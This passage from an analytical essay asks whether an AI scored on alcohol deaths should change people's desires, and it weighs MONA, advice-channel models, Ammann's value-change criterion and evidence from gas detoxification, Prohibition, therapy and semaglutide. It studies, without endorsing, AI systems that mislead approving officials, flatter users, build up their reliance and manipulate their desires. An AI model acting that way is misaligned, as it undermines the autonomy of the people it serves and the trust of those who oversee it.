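In the city, an official might judge each of the AI's monthly proposals. The AI could gain from a slow campaign against desire only if the official foresaw its effects and approved of them, which at least leaves the decision to a human. But the AI would have an incentive to mislead the official, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge. MONA also does not prevent misconduct that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply, and a step that lasts a month allows time for a good deal of emotional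 pressure. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it may reduce performance and they judged the risks from AI at the time to be limited.

Real overseers make mistakes, so it matters how MONA performs when approval is imperfect. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in the toy grid, where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned imitation of it, the best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little chance to show whether it would cheat.

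Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculated how long an interaction must last before an AI benefits from influencing the person it advises. In the model, the AI can only give advice, it receives approval in each round, and some messages make the person more likely to follow its advice in future. If she follows 20% of its advice and a flattering message persuades her to follow a tenth of the advice she would otherwise ignore, she will follow 28% in the next round. In one worked example, the best strategy includes building up her reliance when sessions last 16 rounds, but never when they last 15. A designer who doubled the length of a session for convenience could therefore create an incentive that no earlier test had shown.

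Oberman also found that wiping the system's influence often enough removes the incentive to build it up, though this does not restore what the person has already lost. Oberman modeled how far people rely on advice and left changes in what they want to future work, so the 16-round threshold does not apply directly to drinkers.

### Why desires can change anyway

An AI with nothing to gain from changing desires can still change them by accident. Suppose it must choose between two alcohol bans. The first cuts access from 80% to 40% but makes alcohol glamorous, which raises the share of adults who want to drink heavily from 5% to 8%. The second cuts access only to 44% but doesn't change desire. The first leads to 1,000,000 × 8% × 40% × 1% = 320 deaths a year and the second to 220. But the AI is scored with desire held at 5%, so the first ban counts as 200 deaths and the second as 220. The AI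 therefore picks the first, which leads to 100 more deaths a year.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found side effects in their recommender simulation, which had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Across 100 random seeds, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' preferences, with similar accuracy in predicting clicks, and all the baselines tested worked about equally well. But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

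They conclude that the method is safe only where the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already think critically while others try to sway them in many directions. They add that stability seems hard to prove, though one example can show that something is unstable.

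The desire to drink heavily looks like a poor candidate for this approach, because prices, habits and the company people keep may all affect it, and a ban changes all three. Side effects may also tend to be harmful. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give the example of a user who finds most interesting the content that happens to radicalise him. A recommender would show it to him because he likes it, and would radicalise him without any incentive to do so.

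An AI may also have learned to manipulate people before anyone gave it this score. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that language models seem to pick up manipulative behaviour from the internet text in their training data. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues similarly note that MONA stops training from rewarding a scheme but does not guarantee that the model will never carry one out.

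Engineers could make the AI avoid harmful side effects by putting desires back into its score, but the AI would then have a reason to manage what people want. Alternatively, people could watch how their desires are changing and stop any measure whose effects they dislike, but this works only if the measure has left them able to notice and object.

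## The view that a change of desire is acceptable if the person can steer and undo it

Some researchers think AI will change what people want whatever objective its designers give it, so they judge a change by how it came about. On this view, it is acceptable for an AI to help a woman lose her taste for wine if she could steer the change as it happened and undo it if she disliked where it was heading.

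The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann sets out this view in a series of online essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how values change. She concludes that designers must make sure AI neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones.

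### Why influence is hard to avoid

Ammann's main argument for malleability is that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have never thought about and have to form new values to deal with them. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist or decide that only a strong state can keep the peace, depending on what happens to her.

One objection is that people's deepest values stay fixed and only their means of satisfying them change. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest once she learns it is empty, but she still wants chocolates. Perhaps a man who comes to love poetry has likewise only found a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that anyone can invent a deeper, fixed value to explain any change, so the explanation rules nothing out. The dispute matters less than it seems to in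 the alcohol city, because a man who loves whisky would mind an AI secretly removing that love, whether or not pleasure was what he ultimately wanted.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran draw on psychology to reach a similar conclusion, that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. People are keener on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though both figures give the same information. People also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they had no strong preference before. An AI that merely asked residents how much they wanted to drink might therefore shift their answers. This doesn't make every influence acceptable, so Kanwal and Tran, like Ammann, need a way to tell which ones are.

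### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it and falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects that his friend hears something he is missing. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves jazz as much as she does. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.

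Daniel and Elsa end up with the same love of jazz, so Ammann looks to the process rather than the result to explain why Elsa's case seems wrong. Daniel chose to begin, and he could have slowed down, stopped or changed direction at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then took away her control over what followed. Ammann calls a value change legitimate if the person could direct and correct it while it happened. Ammann takes the word from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures and not on whether its policies are good.

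It is puzzling how Daniel could direct himself towards something he did not yet value. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, presents this as a dilemma. If his new values follow from his old ones, he is only working out the implications of who he already was, but if they don't, it is hard to see how he made the change himself. Ammann relies on Callard's idea of aspiration, in which people pursue something good that they only vaguely understand so far. A heavy drinker who tries a month without alcohol because she suspects there is something good about sober evenings is in much the same position as Daniel.

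Finley's case is harder. A recommender system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had not suspected that jazz was worth exploring, and the company that runs the system wants to make money. But Finley could have closed the app, and nobody used drugs. Ammann thinks the case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change. The criterion is therefore weakest where the city most needs it, because AI influence on drinkers would usually look more like Finley's case than Elsa's. Ammann calls the account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education, where children have rather little control over what shapes them.

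### Causing the wrong changes and preventing the right ones

Ammann uses the idea of performative power to explain how AI could cause illegitimate change. Performative power is a company's ability to change the people whose behaviour its algorithm predicts. A company with a lot of it can make people easier to predict, which is what Russell feared recommenders would do. For example, an assistant that has to guess what its user wants for dinner could guess right more often by narrowing her tastes until she always wants a burger and fries.

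Making people more predictable doesn't always help an AI meet its objective. Many recommenders are designed to get the next click, and clickbait that gets it may make the user harder to predict. Any change that reduced drinking would help the AI in the alcohol city meet its objective, whether or not it made people more predictable. Ammann's criterion still applies in these cases, because the people affected did not direct the change.

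AI could also prevent legitimate change through what the philosopher Nguyen calls value collapse. When people turn something they value into a number, they start to overlook whatever the number leaves out. Students who chase grades may stop noticing their own curiosity, and then are unlikely to discover that grades measure it badly. Suppose the city's AI sends every resident a daily count of the alcohol they drink. A retired man who watches his count may stop noticing that the pub is where he sees his friends, and so never ask whether their company is worth the risk.

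Ammann counts this as a harm partly because, like Mill, she thinks people need room to correct their mistakes about what matters. An AI that kept everyone's desires exactly as they are would therefore also fail her test.

### What Constructive Alignment would have a system do

Kanwal and Tran turn the general view into a design. Their system would track a person's changing preferences in four layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. It would estimate her well-being from what she does and says, and try to improve it. It could choose only policies that satisfy five limits, which they call meta-preferences:

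- Inner coherence: the system does not set the layers against each other. If a father wants a drink tonight but also wants to be dependable, it avoids making the conflict worse and may help him plan his evening.
- Reflective endorsement: the system avoids courses of action that the person would regret when looking back at the end of a set period.
- Bounded influence: the system respects the caps on shifting her preferences from a baseline.
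- Epistemic integrity: the system does not add to her factual errors.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open.

For inner coherence, the system adds up the conflict between layers over time and keeps the total below a limit:

Total conflict = Σ γᵗ × (conflict at time t) ≤ limit

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can give distant conflict less weight. Suppose engineers score the father's conflict from 0 to 1 each week, set γ at 1 and allow a total of 3 over ten weeks. The AI asks him honest questions about his drinking, and his conflict stays at 0.5 a week, so the total reaches 5 and exceeds the limit. If the AI had left him to drink contentedly, the total might have been zero. A strict limit could therefore rule out the kind of doubt that started Daniel listening to jazz. The AI could also lower the total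 by persuading the father that dependability is overrated, and only the other four limits could prevent this.

Reflective endorsement also has a weakness, because the system may have shaped the later self who judges the change. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five limits are the only correct ones. Their description doesn't specify the measurements or the size of each limit, so an engineer could not yet build the system from it.

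### An assistant that loosens its hold when norms change

Tomašev and colleagues also offer a remedy for preference lock-in. Their formulas imply that, with their default settings, a user with an assistant follows steady social change 40 time steps behind, compared with 20 for a user without one. They propose that the assistant should vary the strength of its pull on her:

Change in pull = −η × pull × (gap)² + κ × (normal pull − pull)

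The gap is the distance between the user's values and those that suit current social conditions, while η and κ set how fast the assistant responds. After a sudden change in society the gap is large, so the assistant weakens its pull on the user, then returns it to normal once she has caught up. The assistant should also update its estimate of her values faster while the gap is large. In the simulation, an assistant that weakened its pull but kept its old estimate later pulled the user back towards her former values.

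A real assistant could not measure the gap directly and would need a substitute. The larger problem is the assumption that society is moving in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that old preferences may sometimes protect people. If heavy drinking became fashionable in the city, their assistant would do less to preserve a moderate drinker's old habits just when those habits were keeping her safe. Ammann's criterion would instead depend on whether she had chosen to follow the fashion.

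### The dispute over inauthentic value shifts

People can't steer a change they don't notice, and AI might cause such changes without manipulating anyone. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) raise this worry in *Autonomy by Design* about tools that help professionals make decisions. They hold that autonomy requires a person's motives and values to be her own. A doctor who follows an AI's treatment recommendations for years might, for example, come to rank survival above comfort without deciding to. To guard against this, *Autonomy by Design* recommends choice frictions, features that interrupt an easy decision so that the user has to think about it.

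Buijsman and colleagues call a change of desire an inauthentic value shift when it alienates someone from her practical identity, roughly her sense of who she is. Aboodi objected in a 2025 commentary that these shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not a problem separate from manipulation. He also argued that the concern with authenticity is specific to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. Buijsman and colleagues maintain in their reply, *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026), that designers have to take alienation into account. They add that it is a particular concern for other cultures, because language models tend to follow WEIRD values.

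Aboodi's objection about manipulation has some force. People's values drift unnoticed when they marry, change jobs or move to a new town, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. An AI tool differs because it may push a million people the same way, and its designers could have built it differently. Ammann's criterion also gives a reason for concern even if no one manipulated the doctor, since she had no chance to correct a change she didn't notice.

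The cultural objection seems weaker. A community that cares little about individual authenticity can still object when an imported product erodes its shared values. But that complaint is about the community, and choice frictions for individual users may do little to address it.

### Four questions for the alcohol city

Ammann's criterion suggests four questions about any measure that might change a drinker's desires. The table applies them to five measures.

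| Measure | Does she know about it? | Can she stop it? | Can she reverse the effect? | Can she still hear the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving drug from a clinic, at her request | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the craving returns when she stops taking it | Yes |
| Ban on alcohol | Yes | Only by voting with others | Voters can repeal the ban, but a faded desire may not return | Yes |
| Reordered feed | No | No, because she doesn't know about it | Perhaps | Less and less |
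| Companion chatbot that turns cold | Yes | Yes, but she loses her nightly company | Perhaps | Only if she has other people to talk to |
| Secret suppressant in the water | No | No | Only if someone discovers it | Yes, but it no longer appeals to her |

The clinic does best by this standard, even though its whole purpose is to change a desire. The ban does worse because individual drinkers can't opt out of it, though it mostly leaves their desires alone. A lonely woman has a formal right to stop using the chatbot, but that isn't enough if stopping means losing her only company.

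Someone who has lost a desire rarely wants it back, so the option to reverse the change is most useful while they still have some of that desire. A programme could therefore work in stages and pause after each one to let the person decide whether to continue.

### When the exits are open and nobody leaves

A skilled influencer could answer all four questions acceptably and still produce the change it wanted. Suppose the AI writes every night to the 50,000 residents who want to drink heavily. Each message states its purpose, links to the best case for drinking and includes a stop button. Only 500 people press the button, and after a year half of the 50,000 have lost the desire. They may have been glad of the help, or the AI may have learned when each of them was most tired and which memories hurt, and used that to persuade them.

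The small number of people who left doesn't show whether the rest freely chose to stay. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing humanlike AI, points out that a user who has gradually handed over her judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied. Her consent is therefore poor evidence of autonomy, and disclosure alone can't solve the problem.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes co-reasoning as a safeguard against what he calls value hijacking. The AI would make the user take part in the deliberation and the decision, and would confront her with mismatches between the values she states, the values she hopes to have and what she does. This would make it harder for her to drift. But the AI would still choose which mismatches to raise, and one aiming to reduce her drinking could dwell on the evenings she regretted. Koralus (2025), in *The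 Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about outsiders controlling how people's choices are presented, and wants AI to support decentralised truth-seeking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes agents that look after a user's values, lists how to distinguish genuine moral help from subtle manipulation among its open questions.

The city could at least prevent the AI from counting silence as consent. The messages could stop after a month unless the drinker asked for more, and she could decide after a week without hearing from the AI. This would not stop a very skilled influencer, and some people who would have benefited would forget to renew.

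### People who cannot steer their own desires

Addiction creates the opposite problem, because the person's existing desire would do badly on the same questions. A woman who has tried to quit six times cannot direct or stop her craving. Leaving her alone doesn't protect her ability to steer, because she has already lost much of it. Kanwal and Tran's layers help explain why treatment can respect her, since it weakens a passing want that conflicts with what she wants for her life.

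Letting the AI decide who needs this help is riskier than asking people. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 drinkers want to lose the desire but can't, and the AI judges each person correctly 90% of the time. If it treated everyone it placed in that group, it would treat 9,000 of the 10,000, along with 4,000 others who would rather go on drinking. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion by language models, similarly warns that an AI may undermine the autonomy it is supposed to protect if it follows a poor model of what someone would want on reflection. Asking people avoids most of these mistakes, though it misses those who are too ill or ashamed to answer.

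A drinker might ask for a treatment that she can't stop halfway, such as an implant that suppresses craving for six months. This seems to break Ammann's rule, although being unable to stop may be what she wants. A reader of Ammann's essays made the general point with the example of a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop in the middle. Ammann saw the appeal of the example but doubted that anyone knows what a person's wiser self would accept, or that there is only one such self. With the implant, the drinker's own request can replace a guess about her wiser self, provided she makes it while sober and the treatment has an end date.

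Ammann accepts that the criterion will sometimes block good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. A man who wants to kill his brother could refuse every attempt to change his mind, and the police would have to stop him by other means.

### Who governs the change

Somebody has to set the limits on influence, and whoever does gains some of the power that those limits are meant to contain. In Kanwal and Tran's design, the AI chooses its actions, but designers and institutions control how it presents information and frames options. Somebody must also choose the baseline and the caps. In a model by Tomašev and colleagues, subcultures became less distinct when developers gave every assistant the same central values, even if people had little influence on one another.

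*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on AI advisers, adds that personal advice can turn an injustice into a private project of self-improvement. If a man drinks because his factory closed, an AI that coaches him to want less whisky does nothing about the closure. The commentary calls for putting freedom from domination first, letting the public contest the norms such advisers follow, and recognising that some civic burdens can't be handed to individuals.

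Kanwal and Tran can reply that designers already influence people's preferences, usually without saying how, and that written limits would at least give the public something definite to dispute. They also think the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. That is a good reason to publish the limits, but residents also need the power to change them. Even if the council put the caps to a vote, desires that the AI had helped to shape would influence many residents' votes, much as in the assembly that was supposed to supervise the God Machine. The city could keep a tenth of its residents, chosen by lot, outside the programme. If they wanted much tighter caps than everyone else, the council would have reason to suspect that the programme was producing its own support.

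## Whether changing motives prevents more harm than restricting acts

Before arguing about caps, the council would want to know whether changing what people want saves more lives than limiting what they can do. The two are equal in the alcohol formula only because someone invented the numbers. Defenders of bans and of moral enhancement both appeal to what has worked on real people, and there are good studies of each approach. But the main ones don't test both approaches on the same harm, so comparing them means comparing different outcomes, such as suicides, arrests and drinking.

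### Blocking one route to a harm

The best-known success of act restriction was a change to Britain's household gas. In the early 1960s, cooking gas contained carbon monoxide, and gas poisoning was a common form of suicide. Over the next decade, suppliers made the gas far less poisonous. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) analysed suicide rates in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell markedly among men and women of all ages, in line with the drop in carbon monoxide. Kreitman thought that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have caused the decline.

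The obvious worry is that people who can't use one method will turn to another. Kreitman found that suicides by other methods generally rose, and rose a lot in some groups. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports figures that can be used to estimate how much of the benefit this substitution cancelled.

| | England and Wales | Scotland |
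|---|---|---|
| Years compared | 1962–63 and 1970–71 | 1962 and 1975 |
| Gas suicides as a share of all suicides at the start | 43% | 46% |
| Fall in gas suicides | 85% | 95% |
| Expected fall in all suicides if other methods had stayed level | 37% | 44% |
| Actual fall in all suicides | 33% | 10% |

In England and Wales, total suicides fell by nearly as much as they would have without any substitution. In Scotland, increases in suicides by other methods cancelled more than three-quarters of the benefit. But Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by other methods rose and fell with unemployment between 1955 and 1980 (a correlation of +0.88). They thought the link was complex and probably largely indirect. If unemployment did contribute to the increase in other methods, safer gas saved more lives than the totals suggest.

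Other countries made the same change, and the evidence on whether people switched to other methods is mixed. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of reviews, gives figures for 13 countries. Gas suicides fell in all of them, while suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and stayed about the same in three.

Substitution is often incomplete because a suicidal crisis is usually short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that removing one method may delay an attempt until the dangerous period has passed, and that someone who switches to a less lethal method is more likely to survive. Safer gas changed only the opportunity for suicide, not the reasons people wanted to die, but many of them no longer wanted to once the crisis was over. It also required no surveillance, because it reached every home through the same pipes.

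Locks, street lighting and cameras restrict crime in a similar way. In *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) used 102 evaluations of such measures to test critics' long-held assumption that they only move crime elsewhere. Crime seemed to move in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or at times that the measure had not targeted. Where crime did move, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the amount prevented.

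These percentages count observations, not crimes, so a scheme that moved ten burglaries counts as much as one that moved a thousand. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, and recommends using the figures as a general guide. Evaluators are also more likely to notice a burglar who moves to the next street than one who takes up fraud. Still, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which reviewed 43 studies of larger areas, also found displacement uncommon.

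### When the desire lasts

US Prohibition is a harder test of act restriction than the British gas case, because a heavy drinker's desire for alcohol doesn't pass in an evening and he has years to find another supplier. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. If deaths in the imaginary city followed the same path, a ban would first cut them from 400 a year to 120, and they would then rise to between 240 and 280.

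Even that may overstate what the ban achieved. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might have increased it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that bans by individual states had hardly any effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease. Cirrhosis deaths are an imperfect measure of drinking because someone may drink for decades before dying of the disease, so the deaths can lag well behind a rise in drinking.

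Miron offers three possible explanations for the weak effect. Drinkers may not have cared much about the price, the ban itself may have made alcohol more attractive, or bootleggers may have supplied it so cheaply that the price hardly rose. The data gave some support to the last explanation. The second is the interesting one for an AI, because it would mean that a ban can strengthen the desire it was supposed to leave unchanged.

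Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption just after the repeal of Prohibition was almost the same as in Prohibition's last years, and that it returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level only later. Bootleggers may already have been supplying nearly everyone who wanted to drink. Or the ban may have weakened some people's taste for alcohol, which then took years to recover. The Depression also left many people with little money to spend on drink. The consumption figures are consistent with all three explanations, so they don't settle whether people's desires survive a ban intact.

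Prohibition may also have replaced one harm with another. In *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999), Miron found that US homicide rates rose when governments enforced drug and alcohol bans more strictly, even after he allowed for economic conditions, gun availability and several other factors. He attributed the increase to enforcement. An AI scored only on alcohol deaths would ignore those homicides.

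Safer gas had no such problem, because nobody could make money by putting the carbon monoxide back.

### Training people to pause

Two of the strongest studies on the other side concern cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that lead them to act. The charity Youth Guidance runs a programme of this kind, Becoming a Man, for disadvantaged young men in Chicago. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports two randomised trials of the programme, in 2009–10 and 2013–15. Taking part reduced total arrests by 28–35% while the programme was running. In an earlier version of the paper, Heller and colleagues estimated that the benefits of the programmes they studied were worth five to thirty times the cost, or more.

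Heller and colleagues start from the idea that people handle most situations automatically. A boy who has learned to hit back on his street, where it protects him, may also hit a teacher who grabs his arm. The programme would teach him to stop and ask whether the teacher is a threat. He may want respect and safety as much as ever, but see that hitting the teacher won't get him either. The research doesn't support the claim that the young men wanted to fight less.

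The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is thin. They found suggestive support for the idea that participants slowed down and reflected, but no positive evidence that the programme worked through self-control, "grit", social skills, emotional intelligence or the attention of a mentor. Arrests are also an imperfect measure, since they depend partly on how a young man behaves when the police stop him. But if the explanation is right, the programme changed beliefs about particular situations and left the underlying desires in place, which is more like correcting the woman who drank wine for her heart than taking away her neighbour's love of whisky.

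The therapy in the Liberian trial may have changed motives a little more deeply. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 men at high risk of crime and violence. A lottery had assigned them to eight weeks of low-cost therapy led by non-specialists, about $200 in cash, both, or neither. Ten years later, men who had received therapy alone scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than untreated men on a measure of antisocial behaviour, which included robbery and drug selling. The effect was significantly larger than after one year.

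A drop of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average man only from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, but it can matter more for rare and serious acts. Suppose that robberies are committed only by the roughly 2.3% of men who are more than two standard deviations above the average. If every man moved down by 0.2, that share would fall to 1.4%, a drop of nearly 40%. Blattman and colleagues had described the result more strikingly in a 2022 working paper, which reported that men who received therapy, with or without cash, were about half as likely as the others to engage in various antisocial behaviours.

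The Liberian therapy trained self-control and encouraged the men to think of themselves as law-abiding. The second part concerns norms and identity, and it might explain why the effect grew, because a man who sees himself differently may find different friends and work that help keep him out of trouble. He could still want money as much as he did when he sold drugs. The cash changed the men's opportunities by giving them something to live on or start a business with. Insofar as the results depend on what the men told interviewers, therapy may also have taught some of them what they ought to say.

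Neither programme could do much to a man who refused to take part, because he had to turn up, listen and practise. This kind of treatment therefore needs some consent, whether or not the people running it care about consent.

### Weakening the craving itself

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, comes much closer to changing a desire. It imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that also acts on the brain. Researchers became interested when patients taking such drugs for other reasons found that they wanted less alcohol.

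*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 48 people received low weekly doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. All met the criteria for alcohol use disorder, which covers addiction and milder problems with drinking, but none was trying to cut down. Those on semaglutide reported weaker cravings and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. However, they drank on just as many days, and their average number of drinks per calendar day did not fall significantly.

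One part of the experiment helps to separate desire from self-control. The researchers put each person's favourite drink in front of them and paid them to hold off for up to 50 minutes. Semaglutide did not change how long people waited or whether they drank at all, but among those who drank, the people on the drug drank less. This looks more like a weaker appetite for the next drink than a stronger ability to resist the first, though only 25 people provided complete data on how much they drank.

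Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger trial in Copenhagen, described in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*. They treated 108 people for 26 weeks, aiming for a much higher dose. All the participants had obesity and wanted help with their drinking, and the researchers offered everyone up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26.4 points with the placebo. After adjusting for starting levels, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo.

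The placebo group did well, which suggests that much of the improvement came from therapy, weekly visits and people's own wish to drink less. A blood test for alcohol supported what participants said about their drinking. But 57% of those on semaglutide felt nauseous, compared with 7% of those on placebo, and many participants could therefore have guessed which treatment they were getting.

Because the drug causes nausea, it may just make drinking unpleasant rather than reduce the desire to drink. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation, because it mostly passed while the effect on drinking continued. Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, are less sure and list feeling full and slower digestion as other possibilities. Psychiatric News' *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026) reports on a trial of semaglutide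 tablets in which 50 participants held and smelled their favourite drink for three minutes. Those on the drug craved it about as much as those on a placebo, but outside the laboratory they had fewer cravings and drank less on the days they drank.

All these trials are small and short. According to ABC11's *Could GLP-1 drugs help treat alcohol addiction?* (2026), 18 US veterans' medical centres planned to start recruiting in August 2026 for a much bigger trial of 622 people.

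### Comparing the approaches

| Measure | What changed | Size of effect | Durability | Did the harm move? | Can people reverse it? | Did they consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gas | Opportunity | Suicides down 33% in England and Wales, 10% in Scotland | Gas suicides stayed low | Partly, to other methods | Yes, but nobody has a reason to | No |
| Prohibition | Opportunity, perhaps norms and desire | Drinking down about 70% at first, on one estimate | Down only 30–40% after several years | Probably, to violence | Yes, by voting | Only through politics |
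| Chicago programme | Probably how participants read a situation | Arrests down 28–35% | Measured while it ran | Unknown | They can ignore what they learned | Yes |
| Liberian therapy | Self-control, perhaps identity | 0.2 standard deviations | Stronger after ten years | Unknown | Hard to say | Yes |
| Semaglutide | Craving, perhaps fullness too | About four fewer heavy drinking days a month than with placebo | Unknown once people stop | No sign of it | Probably, by stopping | Yes, in the trials |

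These effect sizes can't be used to rank the approaches, even setting aside that they measure different harms, because safer gas reached everyone while the therapy figures describe people who took part. A measure with a modest effect across a whole country can easily prevent more harm than a very effective programme that few people join. If a programme cut arrests by 30% among young men responsible for a tenth of all arrests, the total would fall by only 3%.

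The evidence doesn't show that either approach lasts longer. Prohibition lost about half its effect while it was still the law, whereas the Liberian therapy's effect grew with no further spending. The earlier cost comparison for the alcohol city had assumed the opposite, that a ban would keep working as long as the city paid its inspectors, while a change of desire might wear off. Durability seems to depend more on whether something keeps working against the intervention than on which approach is used. Bootleggers could profit by building a business around the ban, and a drinker's craving may return when he stops taking semaglutide.

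Displacement may be more common than the table suggests, because researchers have looked for it mainly where they expected it. Criminologists routinely ask whether a new lock moves burglary to the next street. But a trial of therapy compares treated men with untreated men, so it can miss the effect on everyone else. If a treated man stops selling drugs, his customers may buy from someone outside the trial, and the city may have as many drug sales as before.

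Semaglutide is an exception because its trials checked whether people switched to other substances. Klausen and colleagues found no significant difference in smoking or other drug use. Hendershot and colleagues saw cigarette use fall among the 13 smokers in their trial. *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (Kelley, 2026) reports fewer days of cannabis use among people who took the tablets.

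The more durable a change in motives is, the harder it is to reverse. The Liberian result is impressive because the men still behaved differently ten years later, but nobody has shown how a man who regretted such a change would undo it. If semaglutide's effect turns out to end with the injections, it will be less effective at preventing deaths, but people who change their minds will be able to reverse it by stopping. An AI with the alcohol formula would choose the more permanent treatment because it would count only the deaths.

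Consent is less straightforward for semaglutide outside the trials. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) describes a survey of 2,009 US adults, 368 of whom had used a GLP-1 drug. Nearly half of those who drank when they started said they had cut back within three months. That figure has no comparison group and relies on memory, but it suggests many people agreed to a drug for their weight or diabetes and found it changed a different desire. Most would probably be pleased, and they could stop taking the drug, but they had not chosen the change in advance.

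### From volunteers to a whole city

The evidence would support an AI that offered treatment to people who wanted it. If 10,000 of the city's would-be heavy drinkers volunteered and half of them lost the desire, that would save 40 lives a year, as in the earlier treatment example. But 40,000 others would never have volunteered. The therapy trials provide little evidence about those people, who may not attend or may not want to change. To reach them, the AI would need a method that works without their cooperation, and the good results from volunteers could not be used to predict how well it would work.

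Hendershot's trial is a partial and slightly worrying exception. Its participants agreed to take the drug but weren't trying to drink less, and their cravings weakened anyway. A drug may therefore be able to change a desire in someone who has no wish to lose it. The trial doesn't show whether the drug would be as safe without weekly check-ups. Half the people in the city might also be too thin to take it safely, pregnant, or on medicines that interact with it, and an AI that dosed them secretly would get no reports of side effects.

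An AI might exceed past results with either approach. The Copenhagen patients had at most ten therapy sessions, whereas an AI could talk to each drinker every night and adjust what it says. It could also find illegal stills far more reliably than the police of the 1920s, if the city tolerated the surveillance. A trial of a few hundred people also can't show what happens when a whole city's desires change together. Pubs might close and friends might stop offering each other drinks, which would strengthen the effect, or residents might resent the programme and drink in defiance.

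None of these measures came close to ending the harm. Two-thirds of the suicides in England and Wales still happened after the gas became safe, and in Chicago at least 65% of the arrests still happened. An AI could plausibly get nearer to zero harm by changing desires than by restricting access when a person loses the desire completely, but these studies don't test whether that holds for a population.

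The city could test the two approaches by copying the Liberian design. It might divide its million adults into 40 districts and randomly assign ten to tighter limits on access, ten to a voluntary treatment programme, ten to both and ten to neither. Each group would normally have about 100 alcohol deaths a year, and chance would often move that number by ten or so. A measure that halved deaths would stand out within a year, while one that prevented a tenth of them might take many years to detect. The council would also have to count deaths from other causes, and keep counting after the treatment stopped. It would need to check whether people in districts with closed bars were walking to the next district to drink.

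## Whether the person before or after the change should judge it

The council could learn from such a trial how many deaths each programme prevented, but not whether the people who lost the desire to drink were better off without it. The council could ask them, but their answers might depend on whether it asked before or after the change.

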